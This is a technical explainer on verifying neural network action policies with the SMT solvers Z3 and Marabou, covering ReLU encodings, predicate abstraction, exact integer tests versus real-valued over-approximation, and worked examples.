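# Checking neural network properties with Z3 and Marabou: exact tests and continuous over-approximation

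## Questions about a neural network as satisfiability problems

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set. Testing cannot do this because it leaves some inputs unchecked. ACAS Xu, for example, advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers tried replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with neural networks totalling less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out that such simulations are not enough for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a bad advisory can occur between any two simulated points.

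Their alternative was to use a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of constraints. Whether any input makes the network give the wrong advice is a satisfiability problem. The list of constraints is called a query, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values meets all of them and unsatisfiable if none does.

### The networks

A feed-forward network is a fixed chain of arithmetic. Numbers enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer, and nothing flows backwards. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. In a hidden layer it then applies an activation function to the sum. The networks that matter here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

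ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

If u is the list of values in one layer, the next hidden layer is v = ReLU(Wu + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. ReLU applies to each entry of Wu + b separately, leaving positive values unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. W and b are set during training and are constants by the time verification starts.

ReLU makes the network piecewise linear; without it, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula. Each neuron is on one of two linear pieces, called its activation case, and once every neuron's case is fixed, the output is a linear function of the input. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input and two hidden neurons, whose output always equals its input. With one suitable choice of weights, such a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Testing individual inputs can't prove that this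 equals x for all x, but checking two cases can. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the output is −(−x) = x.

The catch is that n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons.

When a network is used to choose among actions, its output layer has one neuron per action, and the usual rule selects the action with the largest output. (ACAS Xu selects the one with the lowest.) A policy is a function that picks an action for every state of a system, so a network plus this rule is a neural action policy.

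### From a property to a query

Suppose a robot steers by such a policy. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a robot with three actions, forward, left and right, whose network takes lidar readings and information about the goal and produces the outputs y₀, y₁ and y₂. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must never drive forward. Real sensors are noisy, so the property has to cover a whole set X of readings around the nominal one:

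for every reading in X, the policy does not choose forward.

A solver looks for single assignments, and a statement about every reading is the wrong shape for that. Its negation has the right shape: there is a reading in X for which the policy does choose forward. The query therefore consists of the bounds that define X, one constraint for each neuron stating how its output depends on its inputs, and the two comparisons y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂. (Writing ≥ rather than > counts a tie as a violation.)

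If the solver finds an assignment that meets all of these constraints, that assignment is a witness: a concrete sensor reading at which the robot drives toward the obstacle, and so a counterexample to the property. If the query is unsatisfiable, no such reading exists, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many readings in X. "Unsatisfiable" is therefore the desired answer, which newcomers often find backwards because the word sounds like bad news.

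A "satisfiable" answer is easier to check than an "unsatisfiable" one. To check a witness, one runs the network on its input values and looks at the outputs. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no comparable shortcut, because it is a claim about every input. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding these queries is NP-complete, so a proposed witness is quick to check, but every known method of finding one or ruling one out can take exponential time in the worst case.

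A second common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the decision. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate receives the same label as x. The negation is that some x′ in that box receives a different label. With five possible labels, this is a disjunction over the other four, so a simple way to check it is to run a separate query for each. The network is robust at x if all four queries are unsatisfiable.

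Katz and colleagues tested this on one of the ACAS Xu networks at five arbitrary points. At the first point, their solver found a label-changing input within δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. At three of the others, it proved that none exists within 0.1. Larger boxes took much longer to check. At the fifth point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1.

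A counterexample shows that a network violates a property as written, but deciding whether the network or the property is at fault can take human judgement. Another ACAS Xu property stated that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory. The solver found violations in 35 networks. The researchers concluded that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the other aircraft is far away.

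### Satisfiability modulo theories

The oldest satisfiability problems involve only variables that are true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Constraints on a neural network involve numbers, so they need a richer language. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, is in the definition of Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, the problem of determining whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some background theory. The theory fixes what the symbols mean: in a theory of arithmetic, + is addition and ≤ is the usual order. Bjørner and Nachmanson, in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, work through a small example:

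(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0

If each inequality is treated only as a statement that is true or false, all three can be true together. They cannot all hold for actual numbers, because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum. The formula is still satisfiable, for instance by x = 1 and y = −2. SMT solvers typically handle the logic and the arithmetic separately. One component chooses which atomic statements to make true, and a theory solver checks whether any numbers fit that choice.

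The relevant theory for neural networks is linear arithmetic. Its atoms compare a sum of variables, each multiplied by a constant, with another constant, as in 3x − 2y ≤ 7. It does not allow products of two variables. A trained network can be expressed in this theory because its weights are constants, so the sum inside each neuron is linear in the values of the previous layer. ReLU is not linear, but its input x and output y satisfy one of two sets of linear constraints, either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x < 0 and y = 0. The restriction to linear constraints matters because, as Barrett and Tinelli note, satisfiability over the integers becomes undecidable once variables may multiply one another, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

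In linear arithmetic, variables range over either the real numbers or the integers. The constraint 2x = 1, for example, has the solution x = 0.5 over the reals but no integer solution. For conjunctions of linear constraints over the reals, the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm, works well in practice. Over the integers, solvers start from the same method but need further techniques to find whole-number solutions.

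Whether the input variables should be integers or reals depends on what they represent. Positions on a grid, counts of objects and loads on a truck take whole values. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, run their experiments on Racetrack, a benchmark in which a car drives over a discrete map, here 35 by 12 cells. The car's state consists of two position components and two velocity components, all integers. The network that steers the car is a formula over the reals, so it also produces an output for position 2.5, where the car can never be.

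A toy network makes the consequence concrete. Let the input x be an integer from 0 to 3, and let the network have two hidden neurons and compute

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5).

Suppose the property is that f(x) stays below 0.25. The outputs at the four possible inputs are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so the property holds. It fails over the reals because f rises between 1 and 2 to a peak of f(1.5) = 0.5. A solver that treats x as a real number can return x = 1.5 as a witness, which satisfies every constraint in the query but is not a possible input.

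Four possible inputs don't require a solver, because the network can be run on each one. But the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states, and running the network on all of them is no longer a good option.

### What each answer is worth

An exact test is a query that keeps the integer variables as integers, so its solutions are exactly the violations that can occur. An over-approximate test allows every case that can occur and perhaps some that cannot. For example, replacing the integers from 0 to 3 with the whole interval from 0 to 3 is an over-approximation, because the interval contains all four integers and also the non-integer values between them.

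A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require all formal methods to be sound but accept that a tool may have to give up completeness. An incomplete tool sometimes fails to terminate or reports a correct program as incorrect, which they call a false alarm. The witness x = 1.5 above is a false alarm.

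Over-approximation preserves soundness because if no real number between 0 and 3 violates the property, no integer in that range does either. However, the property can hold for every integer in the range and still fail for some other real number in it.

| Answer | From an exact test | From an over-approximate test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | The property holds | The property holds |
| Satisfiable, with a witness | The property is false, and the witness is a counterexample | Undecided, unless the witness turns out to be a possible input, in which case the property is false |
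| No answer within the time limit | Undecided | Undecided |

The exception in the middle row matters in practice because a solver over the reals can return whole numbers. When it does, the witness is as valid as one from an exact test.

A solver can be complete for the queries it accepts and still give only an over-approximate test of the original question. Marabou, one of the two solvers that Vinzent and Hoffmann use, is an example. Marzari and colleagues list it as sound and complete, which is correct for queries over the reals. When the inputs are actually integers, the test is over-approximate because the query also allows non-integer values, so improving the solver's search would not make it exact.

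### Z3 and Marabou

Z3 is a general-purpose SMT solver from Microsoft Research that is widely used in software verification. De Moura and Bjørner (2008) introduced it in *Z3*. The solver handles integers, reals, and data types such as arrays and bit vectors, and it treats a neural network like any other large formula.

Marabou is a solver for neural networks. It takes linear constraints together with piecewise-linear ones such as ReLU and decides whether any real numbers satisfy them all. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), it began as a from-scratch reimplementation of the Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues.

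Marcel Vinzent and Jörg Hoffmann, of Saarland University, combined Z3 and Marabou in a 2021 paper at PRL, a workshop on planning and reinforcement learning. They use Z3 for the exact tests and Marabou for the over-approximation, which relaxes the integer variables to real ones. A fuller conference paper with the same title, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, followed in 2022. It kept the Racetrack benchmark and added Blocksworld, SlidingTiles and a simple Transport domain.

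Vinzent and Hoffmann want to verify a harder property than the one in the robot example. They check whether the policy, starting from any state in a given set, can ever bring the system into an unsafe state. Checking individual decisions does not settle this. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still violate safety, because small errors compound over a long run. Vinzent and Hoffmann sort the states into groups and ask, for one pair of groups after another, whether the policy can move the system from the first group to the second. Every query contains the entire network, and verifying a single policy can take a great many queries.

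## The query: can the policy move the system from one group of states to another?

Turning that question into a query requires a formal description of the system, its possible moves and the groups of states. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann give all three in their 2022 paper, and the later papers in the series build on the same definitions.

### States, operators and labels

A system has a finite set of state variables. Each one takes integer values between a lower and an upper bound, and a state gives every variable a value. The system moves by operators, and an operator has three parts:

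- a guard, which is a linear condition that must hold before the move;
- an update, which gives new values to some of the variables as linear expressions of the old values (the other variables keep theirs);
- a label, which is the name of the action that the operator belongs to.

A small example system has one state variable x with the domain {0, 1, 2, 3} and two actions, a and b. The operator for a has the update x := x + 1 and the guard x ≤ 2, which keeps x within its domain. Action b is a wait action whose operator has no guard and leaves x unchanged.

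Labels and operators are separate because several operators may share a label. In SlidingTiles, a puzzle in which numbered tiles slide into an empty square, the policy has only four labels: left, right, up and down. Each label covers one operator per tile, since the effect of "left" depends on which tile is next to the gap. Moves in this version can also fail, so each operator has a second version that leaves the tile in place and adds one to a cost counter. So when the policy chooses "left", the verifier has to allow for both outcomes. The small number of labels also helped with training. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann found that policies with many actions often selected ones that were impossible in the current state.

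The twin operators model the possibility that a move fails, but not how often it does. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) replaces each operator's single update with a probability distribution over updates and keeps most of the other definitions.

Once a policy is fixed, the system can make only the moves that carry the label the policy picks. Restricting the state space to these moves gives the policy-restricted state space. If the policy picks a label with no applicable operator, such as a at x = 3, execution stops.

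The safety property consists of two conditions, one describing the possible start states and the other describing the unsafe states. In the Transport benchmark, a truck carries packages across a bridge, and a state is unsafe if the truck crosses with more than one package on board. At the start, the truck and all 15 packages may be anywhere on the near side. This short condition describes more than 11.7 million start states.

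### Grouping the states

Predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi introduced in 1997, groups states instead of handling them one at a time. It uses a set of predicates, which here are linear constraints on the state variables, such as x ≥ 2 or x ≤ y. States that agree on the truth value of every predicate form one group, called an abstract state. A set of m predicates gives at most 2ᵐ abstract states. Some combinations of truth values match no state. For example, x ≥ 3 can't be true when x ≥ 2 is false.

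In the tiny system, the single predicate x ≥ 2 produces two abstract states, {0, 1} and {2, 3}.

Abstract state A has a transition to abstract state A′ if at least one state in A has a move to a state in A′, even if every other state in A goes elsewhere. Similarly, A counts as a start state if it contains any start state, and as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. When we count only the moves that the policy takes, the resulting graph is called the policy predicate abstraction.

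The abstraction has a transition from one group to another whenever the policy can move at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. This rule makes safety proofs possible. If the policy is unsafe, its moves lead through some states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from a start state to an unsafe one. Each move gives the abstraction a transition, so the groups containing these states form a path. The group of s₀ counts as a start state and the group of sₙ counts as unsafe, so this path also leads from start to unsafe. Therefore, if the abstraction has no such path, the policy is safe. This holds for any n, so one search of the finite graph covers executions of every length.

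A path from start to unsafe in the abstraction does not prove that the system is unsafe. Suppose that, in the tiny system without the policy, x starts at 3 and x = 2 is unsafe. The system is safe because no move lowers x. But 2 and 3 are in the same group, so that group is both a start state and unsafe, and the abstraction contains a path of length zero from start to unsafe. Such a path is spurious, meaning that no real execution follows it. Adding the predicate x ≥ 3 puts 2 and 3 into separate groups, and the proof succeeds because no transition leads from {3} to {2}.

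A poor choice of predicates can make a proof fail, but any proof that succeeds is still correct. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann supplied the predicates by hand, and later methods find them automatically.

Any shortcut in computing the transitions has to err towards including too many, because a missing transition can hide a real danger and so produce a false proof. Extra transitions can create spurious paths that prevent a proof.

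### The transition test

To build the abstraction, one has to decide for many pairs of groups whether a transition exists. Leaving the policy aside at first, the question for an operator o and groups A and A′ is this:

is there a state s in A such that the guard of o holds in s and the update of o takes s into A′?

This is a satisfiability problem in linear integer arithmetic. The query describes the state before the move with the ordinary variables and the state after it with primed copies, so x′ is the value of x after the move. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann give an example with two variables x and y, both from 0 to 5, and the predicate x ≥ y. The operator has the guard x ≥ y and the update x := x − 1. Can it take the system from a state where the predicate is true to one where it is false? The query is

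x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, not (x′ ≥ y), and 0 ≤ x, y, x′ ≤ 5.

The constraint x ≥ y appears only once and serves as both the guard and the description of the source group. The solutions are the states with x = y, from x = y = 1 to x = y = 5. The witness x = y = 1, for example, leads to x′ = 0. The state x = y = 0 is not a solution because the move would take x to −1, which is outside the bound on x′.

With a policy, the test gets one more condition:

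is there a state s in A such that the guard of o holds in s, the update of o takes s into A′, **and the policy chooses the label of o in s**?

A single state has to meet all of these conditions. A group may contain one state from which the operator leads to A′ and another in which the policy chooses the operator's label, but if no state meets both conditions, there is no transition. Checking the conditions separately can therefore rule out a transition but cannot confirm one.

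The extra condition adds the whole network to the query. Checks of single decisions, like the one on the robot with the obstacle ahead, also include the network, but as Marzari and colleagues note, they need no model of the environment. A transition test needs both the network and such a model, so its answer is only as accurate as the guards and updates written for the system.

### The complete encoding

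The query for moving from A to A′ by an operator with label l is the conjunction of everything in the table below. For a neuron, w₁, w₂, … are its weights and z₁, z₂, … are the outputs of the previous layer.

| Part of the query | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Domains before the move | lower bound ≤ v ≤ upper bound, v an integer, for each state variable v |
| Domains after the move | the same bounds for v′, for each variable v that the operator updates |
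| Source group | for each predicate p: p if it is true in A, not p if it is false |
| Target group | for each predicate p: p or not p as in A′, with v′ in place of each updated v |
| Guard | the guard of the operator |
| Update | v′ = the update expression for v, for each updated variable v |
| Network inputs | z = v, for each input neuron and its state variable v |
| Hidden neurons | h = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + bias, and z = ReLU(h), for each hidden neuron |
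| Output neurons | n = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + bias, for each output neuron |
| Choice of action | nₗ > nₖ, for each label k other than l |

The constraints down to the update form the test without the policy. The remaining constraints require that the policy chooses l. Each hidden neuron contributes one linear equation for its weighted sum h and one ReLU constraint. Output neurons have no activation function, so each needs only a linear equation. In an exact test, only the state variables are integers. The variables h, z and n still range over the real numbers, because weights are generally fractions.

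Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the network. The largest Racetrack network that Vinzent and Hoffmann trained in 2021 has four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine actions. Its part of the query consists of 137 linear equations with 4,928 weights in total, 128 ReLU constraints and 8 strict inequalities. The equations are easy to handle, but the 128 ReLU constraints allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of activation cases.

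Vinzent and Hoffmann restrict predicates to inequalities and negate them by shifting the constant by one, so the negation of x ≥ 2 is x ≤ 1. This is equivalent to x < 2 for integers but stronger for real numbers, because 1.5 satisfies x < 2 but not x ≤ 1. The choice can therefore affect a relaxed test.

The last row also uses a strict inequality. If two outputs tie for the largest value in some state, no label satisfies its row, so the query has no solution there. A program that runs the policy would still pick one of the two actions, so the query misses a transition, which is the dangerous kind of error. Writing ≥ instead of > would fix this but occasionally add an extra transition. Exact ties between the outputs of a trained network are presumably rare in practice, and the strict form is still standard in this line of work.

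The last row also changes if the policy may choose only among applicable actions, a common arrangement known as applicability filtering. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added it because a policy without the filter can be safe merely by stalling, that is, by choosing an impossible action that ends the execution. With the filter, the row for each competing label k becomes

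nₗ > nₖ, or no operator with label k is applicable.

"No operator is applicable" means that every operator with that label fails at least one condition in its guard. With r operators and m conditions in each guard, there are mʳ ways to choose one failed condition per operator, and a naive encoding lists them all. Most of the 2024 paper is about avoiding this enumeration.

### The running example

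To complete the tiny system, give it a policy. The network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(2x − 3) and u₂ = ReLU(3 − 2x).

Its outputs are n_a = 1/2 and n_b = u₁ + u₂. Since 2x − 3 and 3 − 2x are negatives of each other, at most one of u₁ and u₂ is above zero, and their sum is |2x − 3|. The policy therefore chooses a only if |2x − 3| < 1/2. The outputs are equal only at x = 1.25 and x = 1.75, which are not states of the system, so the strict inequality does not affect the choice of action in any state.

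The simplest question about this policy is whether it ever chooses a. As a query:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, with x an integer
- h₁ = 2x − 3 and u₁ = ReLU(h₁)
- h₂ = 3 − 2x and u₂ = ReLU(h₂)
- n_a = 1/2 and n_b = u₁ + u₂
- n_a > n_b

Now take the predicate x ≥ 2 again. The transition test for a, from "x ≥ 2 is false" to "x ≥ 2 is true", consists of all the constraints above and these:

- 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 3, with x′ an integer
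- not (x ≥ 2), for the source group
- x′ ≥ 2, for the target group
- x ≤ 2, the guard
- x′ = x + 1, the update

Without the network, this test would be satisfiable, because x = 1 leads to x′ = 2, so whether the transition exists under the policy depends on the network. Any witness for the transition test also satisfies all of the simpler query's constraints, so if the policy never chooses a, the transition cannot exist. Both queries have two ReLU constraints and therefore four combinations of activation cases, few enough to work through by hand. They are solved below, first with Z3 and then with real-valued inputs.

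### One copy of the network or one for every step

A more direct way to look for unsafe behaviour needs no groups. A single query can describe a whole path in which s₀ is a start state, the policy's choice in s₀ leads to s₁, its choice in s₁ leads to s₂, and so on up to an unsafe state s_L. This is called bounded model checking because it covers only paths up to a chosen length L.

The query grows with the number of steps because the network makes a decision at each one, on different inputs. Each decision needs its own variables and constraints, so L decisions require L copies of the network. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), which uses such queries to explain sequences of decisions, describes this as a network k times larger than the original for k steps. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues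 (2018) also define their systems' behaviour by repeatedly applying the network and the environment. They encode it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some integer variables.

A transition test contains one copy of the network, however long the paths in the abstraction are. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann regard this as the main advantage of the approach, because solvers reason about one decision at a time rather than a sequence. For the Racetrack network above, a path of ten steps means 1,280 ReLU constraints in one query. In the worst case, that query has 2¹²⁸⁰ combinations of activation cases, while ten separate tests have at most ten times 2¹²⁸ in total. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, so neither number predicts a running time, but the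 queries do get harder as paths get longer. When Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann ran a simple bounded model checker on Racetrack for up to 12 hours, it completed paths of length 12 for a network with 16 neurons per hidden layer and of length 7 for one with 64. On the 8-puzzle version of SlidingTiles, with 64 neurons per layer, it did not finish the paths of length 1.

A second limitation of bounded model checking is that a negative answer for length L doesn't rule out longer paths to an unsafe state. In a finite system, the search can in principle stop at some length, because a shortest path to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice. That length is 3 for the four states of the running example, but for a system with billions of states it is too large to be useful. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) still unrolls paths step by step, but also searches for inductive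 invariants, which are conditions that every move preserves. This allows it to prove some properties for executions of unlimited length.

The whole-path query has the advantage of avoiding spurious paths, because its witness is a real execution from start to finish. Separate transition tests can produce spurious paths, because their witnesses need not fit together. The policy may move from some state in A to a state t in B, and from a different state t′ in B to an unsafe state, but have no way of getting from t to t′. The abstraction then contains a path from A through B to the unsafe group, even though every test along it was answered correctly. Transition tests are also numerous, since for a given group and operator almost any other group could be the target, and the number of groups can double with every added predicate. Testing transitions separately is therefore practical only if each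 test is fast enough to run many times.

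## The exact test with Z3

Most of a transition test consists of linear constraints that must all hold: the bounds, the guard, the update and the weighted sums. Z3 passes these to its arithmetic solver. Each ReLU constraint can hold in two ways, and nearly all the work is finding a combination of these ways that satisfies the other constraints, or showing that none exists.

### Writing ReLU as a conditional

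Z3 has no built-in ReLU. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann therefore write each hidden neuron, with weighted sum h and output z, as an if-then-else expression:

z = (if h ≥ 0 then h else 0)

This amounts to two clauses, which are statements joined by "or":

- h < 0, or z = h
- h ≥ 0, or z = 0

Either truth value of h ≥ 0 satisfies one clause and reduces the other to an equation for z. A network with n hidden neurons has n such truth values, so there are 2ⁿ combinations of activation cases. Once all n values are fixed, the arithmetic solver can decide the remaining constraints by itself.

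Until the search fixes a neuron's case, however, the two clauses give the arithmetic solver almost no information. The linear constraints allow z to be −5 or a million. The solver may therefore find a contradiction that involves several neurons only after the search has fixed the case of each one. Katz and colleagues report that solvers using this encoding do reach the exponential worst case in practice, which limits the encoding to very small networks.

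### How the search skips combinations

Z3 picks truth values with a SAT engine, a program that solves formulas whose variables are only true or false. The engine fixes one value at a time and derives whatever follows. The arithmetic solver checks the choices made so far and, if they contradict each other, returns the ones responsible. The SAT engine then adds a clause that forbids that combination and goes back to an earlier point in the search. This method is called conflict-driven clause learning.

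*Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, traces this process on the small formula used earlier, (x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0. Suppose the SAT engine makes both x > 0 and y > 0 true. The arithmetic solver finds that this contradicts x + y < 0, and Z3 adds the clause "not (x > 0), or not (y > 0)". The engine withdraws its last choice, and the new clause makes y > 0 false. The remaining constraints have a solution. The arithmetic solver can also work out that y > 0 must be false as soon as x > 0 is true, before the engine makes the wrong choice.

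A shorter new clause excludes more combinations of neuron cases. If a conflict involves the cases of k neurons out of n, the clause excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations. In a network with 128 ReLU neurons, the clause from a conflict among ten of them excludes one combination in every 1,024, while the clause from a conflict among all 128 excludes a single combination.

Explanations should therefore be as short as possible. In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, Dutertre and de Moura call minimal explanations critical. An explanation is minimal if no constraint can be dropped from it. Two of their solvers that produce minimal explanations improved dramatically on a predecessor that did not. In a fully connected network, each neuron's equation contains every neuron of the previous layer, so an explanation that relies on such an equation tends to be long even when it is minimal.

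### Simplex with exact fractions

Z3's arithmetic solver builds on the version of the simplex method that Dutertre and de Moura published in 2006. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, nearly every leading SMT solver has used this version as its core for linear arithmetic, including CVC4, MathSAT and Yices.

The method first assigns a variable to each linear expression. For example, the constraint x + y ≤ 2 becomes the equation s = x + y and the bound s ≤ 2. The equations hold throughout the search, and only the bounds change as the SAT engine makes and undoes choices. Undoing a choice takes little computation because the solver only has to restore the old bounds.

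Dutertre and de Moura give an example with two equations, s₁ = y − x and s₂ = x + y. All four variables start at 0, and the bounds arrive one at a time:

1. x ≤ −4. The solver sets x to −4, so s₁ becomes 4 and s₂ becomes −4.
2. x ≥ −8. The current values already satisfy this.
3. s₁ ≤ 1. The value of s₁ is too large. The solver rearranges the equations into y = x + s₁ and s₂ = 2x + s₁, so that it can set s₁ directly. This step is called a pivot. With s₁ = 1, y becomes −3 and s₂ becomes −7.
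4. s₂ ≥ −3. Since s₂ = 2x + s₁, it can rise only if x or s₁ rises, and both are already at their upper bounds. The constraints have no solution.

The explanation also comes from the last equation. The bounds x ≤ −4 and s₁ ≤ 1 imply s₂ ≤ −7, which contradicts s₂ ≥ −3. The explanation omits x ≥ −8 because the contradiction does not depend on it.

The policy's choice of action is a strict comparison, so the solver must also handle strict inequalities. Dutertre and de Moura replace n < 1/2 with n ≤ 1/2 − δ, where δ stands for an arbitrarily small positive number. The solver keeps δ as a symbol during the computation and substitutes a small enough fraction at the end.

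Z3 does all of this with fractions of unlimited size, so it makes no rounding errors, but this makes it slower. Monniaux (2009) observed in *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure* that simplex over exact fractions performs well on typical program-analysis problems, whose inequalities have few variables and small coefficients. It is slow on denser problems with larger coefficients, such as those a fully connected network produces. A weight of 0.1 stored in single precision is actually the fraction 13,421,773/134,217,728. The product of two such weights can have a denominator of 2⁵⁴, and every pivot multiplies and divides the coefficients again.

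In *Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3*, Z3 developers Bjørner and Nachmanson (2025) call the solver's exact arithmetic a "show-stopper" for applications centred on linear programming, and name Marabou as an example. Z3's developers also built a floating-point version, but could not make backtracking efficient enough for it to be practical.

### From fractions to whole numbers

So far the solver has treated every variable as a real number. If the constraints have no solution even over the reals, the arithmetic solver can report a conflict immediately. If simplex finds a solution, some state variables may have fractional values, and Z3 has several ways to deal with them.

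Z3 first tries to repair a solution that has non-integer values. Bjørner and colleagues give an example with y = x/2 and z = x/3, where x, y and z must be integers and x is between 3 and 10. Simplex starts with x = 3, which makes y = 1.5. Moving x to 6 gives y = 3 and z = 2, which solves the problem without a case split. Another technique tightens every inequality enough that any solution of the tightened system can be rounded to integers and still satisfy the original inequalities.

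Z3 also tries to prove quickly that no integer solution exists. For example, 2x + 6y + 3 = 0 has none because 2x + 6y is always even. This divisibility test requires every variable in the equation to be an integer, so it can apply to the equations for updates but not to those for neurons, which contain real variables.

If neither approach gives an answer, Z3 excludes the current fractional solution, for example by branching. When simplex assigns 1/2 to an integer variable x, Z3 creates the new statement x ≤ 0. The SAT engine can make this statement true or false, where false means x ≥ 1. Branches are ordinary choices for the SAT engine, so a conflict clause can combine them with the cases of neurons. Branching on state variables always ends, because each variable has finitely many values and every branch removes at least one.

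The solver can instead add a cut, a new inequality that every integer solution satisfies but the current fractional solution does not. For example, if x and y are integers, 2x + 4y ≤ 3 implies 2x + 4y ≤ 2, because the left side is even. Z3 mainly uses Gomory cuts, which also work when only some of the variables are integers. Dutertre and de Moura found that in several cases these cuts made the search converge much faster than branching alone.

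### Does the policy ever choose a?

The running example, in which x is an integer from 0 to 3, is small enough to solve by hand. The policy chooses a if n_b, the sum of the two hidden neurons' outputs, is below 1/2.

| h₁ = 2x − 3 | h₂ = 3 − 2x | n_b | Real values of x with n_b < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 0 | x = 1.5 |
| ≥ 0 | < 0 | 2x − 3 | 1.5 < x < 1.75 |
| < 0 | ≥ 0 | 3 − 2x | 1.25 < x < 1.5 |
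| < 0 | < 0 | (impossible) | none |

If 2x − 3 is at least 0, x must lie in [1.5, 1.75), and if it is negative, x must lie in (1.25, 1.5). Neither interval contains an integer, so the query is unsatisfiable and the policy never chooses a.

Z3 would reach the same answer without working through the table row by row. Its actual order of steps depends on its heuristics, but one possible run is this:

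1. The SAT engine makes h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 true. Simplex finds the only real solution, x = 1.5.
2. Because x has to be an integer, Z3 creates the statement x ≤ 1 and tries it as true. Then h₁ is at most −1, which contradicts h₁ ≥ 0. Z3 adds the clause "not (x ≤ 1), or not (h₁ ≥ 0)". As long as h₁ ≥ 0 is true, x must now be at least 2.
3. With x ≥ 2, h₂ is at most −1, so h₂ ≥ 0 must be false and the second neuron's output is 0.
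4. The first neuron's output is 2x − 3, which is at least 1. This makes n_b at least 1, above the limit of 1/2. The whole contradiction follows from h₁ ≥ 0, so Z3 concludes that h₁ is negative in any solution.
5. With h₁ negative, the first neuron's output is 0 and x is below 1.5, so x is at most 1. Then the second neuron's output, 3 − 2x, is at least 1, and n_b is again too large. No choices are left, and Z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

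Step 4 excludes the first two rows of the table at once. In a network with more neurons, the same step would exclude half of all combinations.

The result also rules out the transition from {0, 1} to {2, 3}. This is easy to check here by running the network on all four states. The values of n_b are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the policy always waits.

### What "exact" covers

The test is exact for a mathematical model in which the state variables have integer domains, every weight is an exact fraction, and the network's intermediate values are computed in exact real arithmetic. A deployed network rounds its intermediate results, so it can behave differently from this model. Urban and Miné note that verification tools may be sound only for such an idealised semantics, and that this limitation should be stated. Modelling finite-precision arithmetic directly is harder in theory. *DNN Verification, Reachability,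 and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that verifying quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers, is PSPACE-hard for specifications over bit vectors.

### How hard the queries are

Katz and colleagues showed that ReLU queries are NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into them. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to satisfy all clauses at once. If true is 1 and false is 0, a clause with the entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

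y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. If we add up the values for all clauses and require the total to equal the number of clauses, we get a query that is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. A solver that could decide every ReLU query quickly could therefore decide every 3-SAT formula quickly.

This construction works as it stands for integer inputs from 0 to 1. Real inputs need extra neurons that keep x close to 0 or 1, and the original proof has a mistake in this step. It requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for some small ε, which allows x = 0.5 because the sum there is 0. Requiring the sum to equal ε would fix this, because only x = 0 and x = 1 reach that value.

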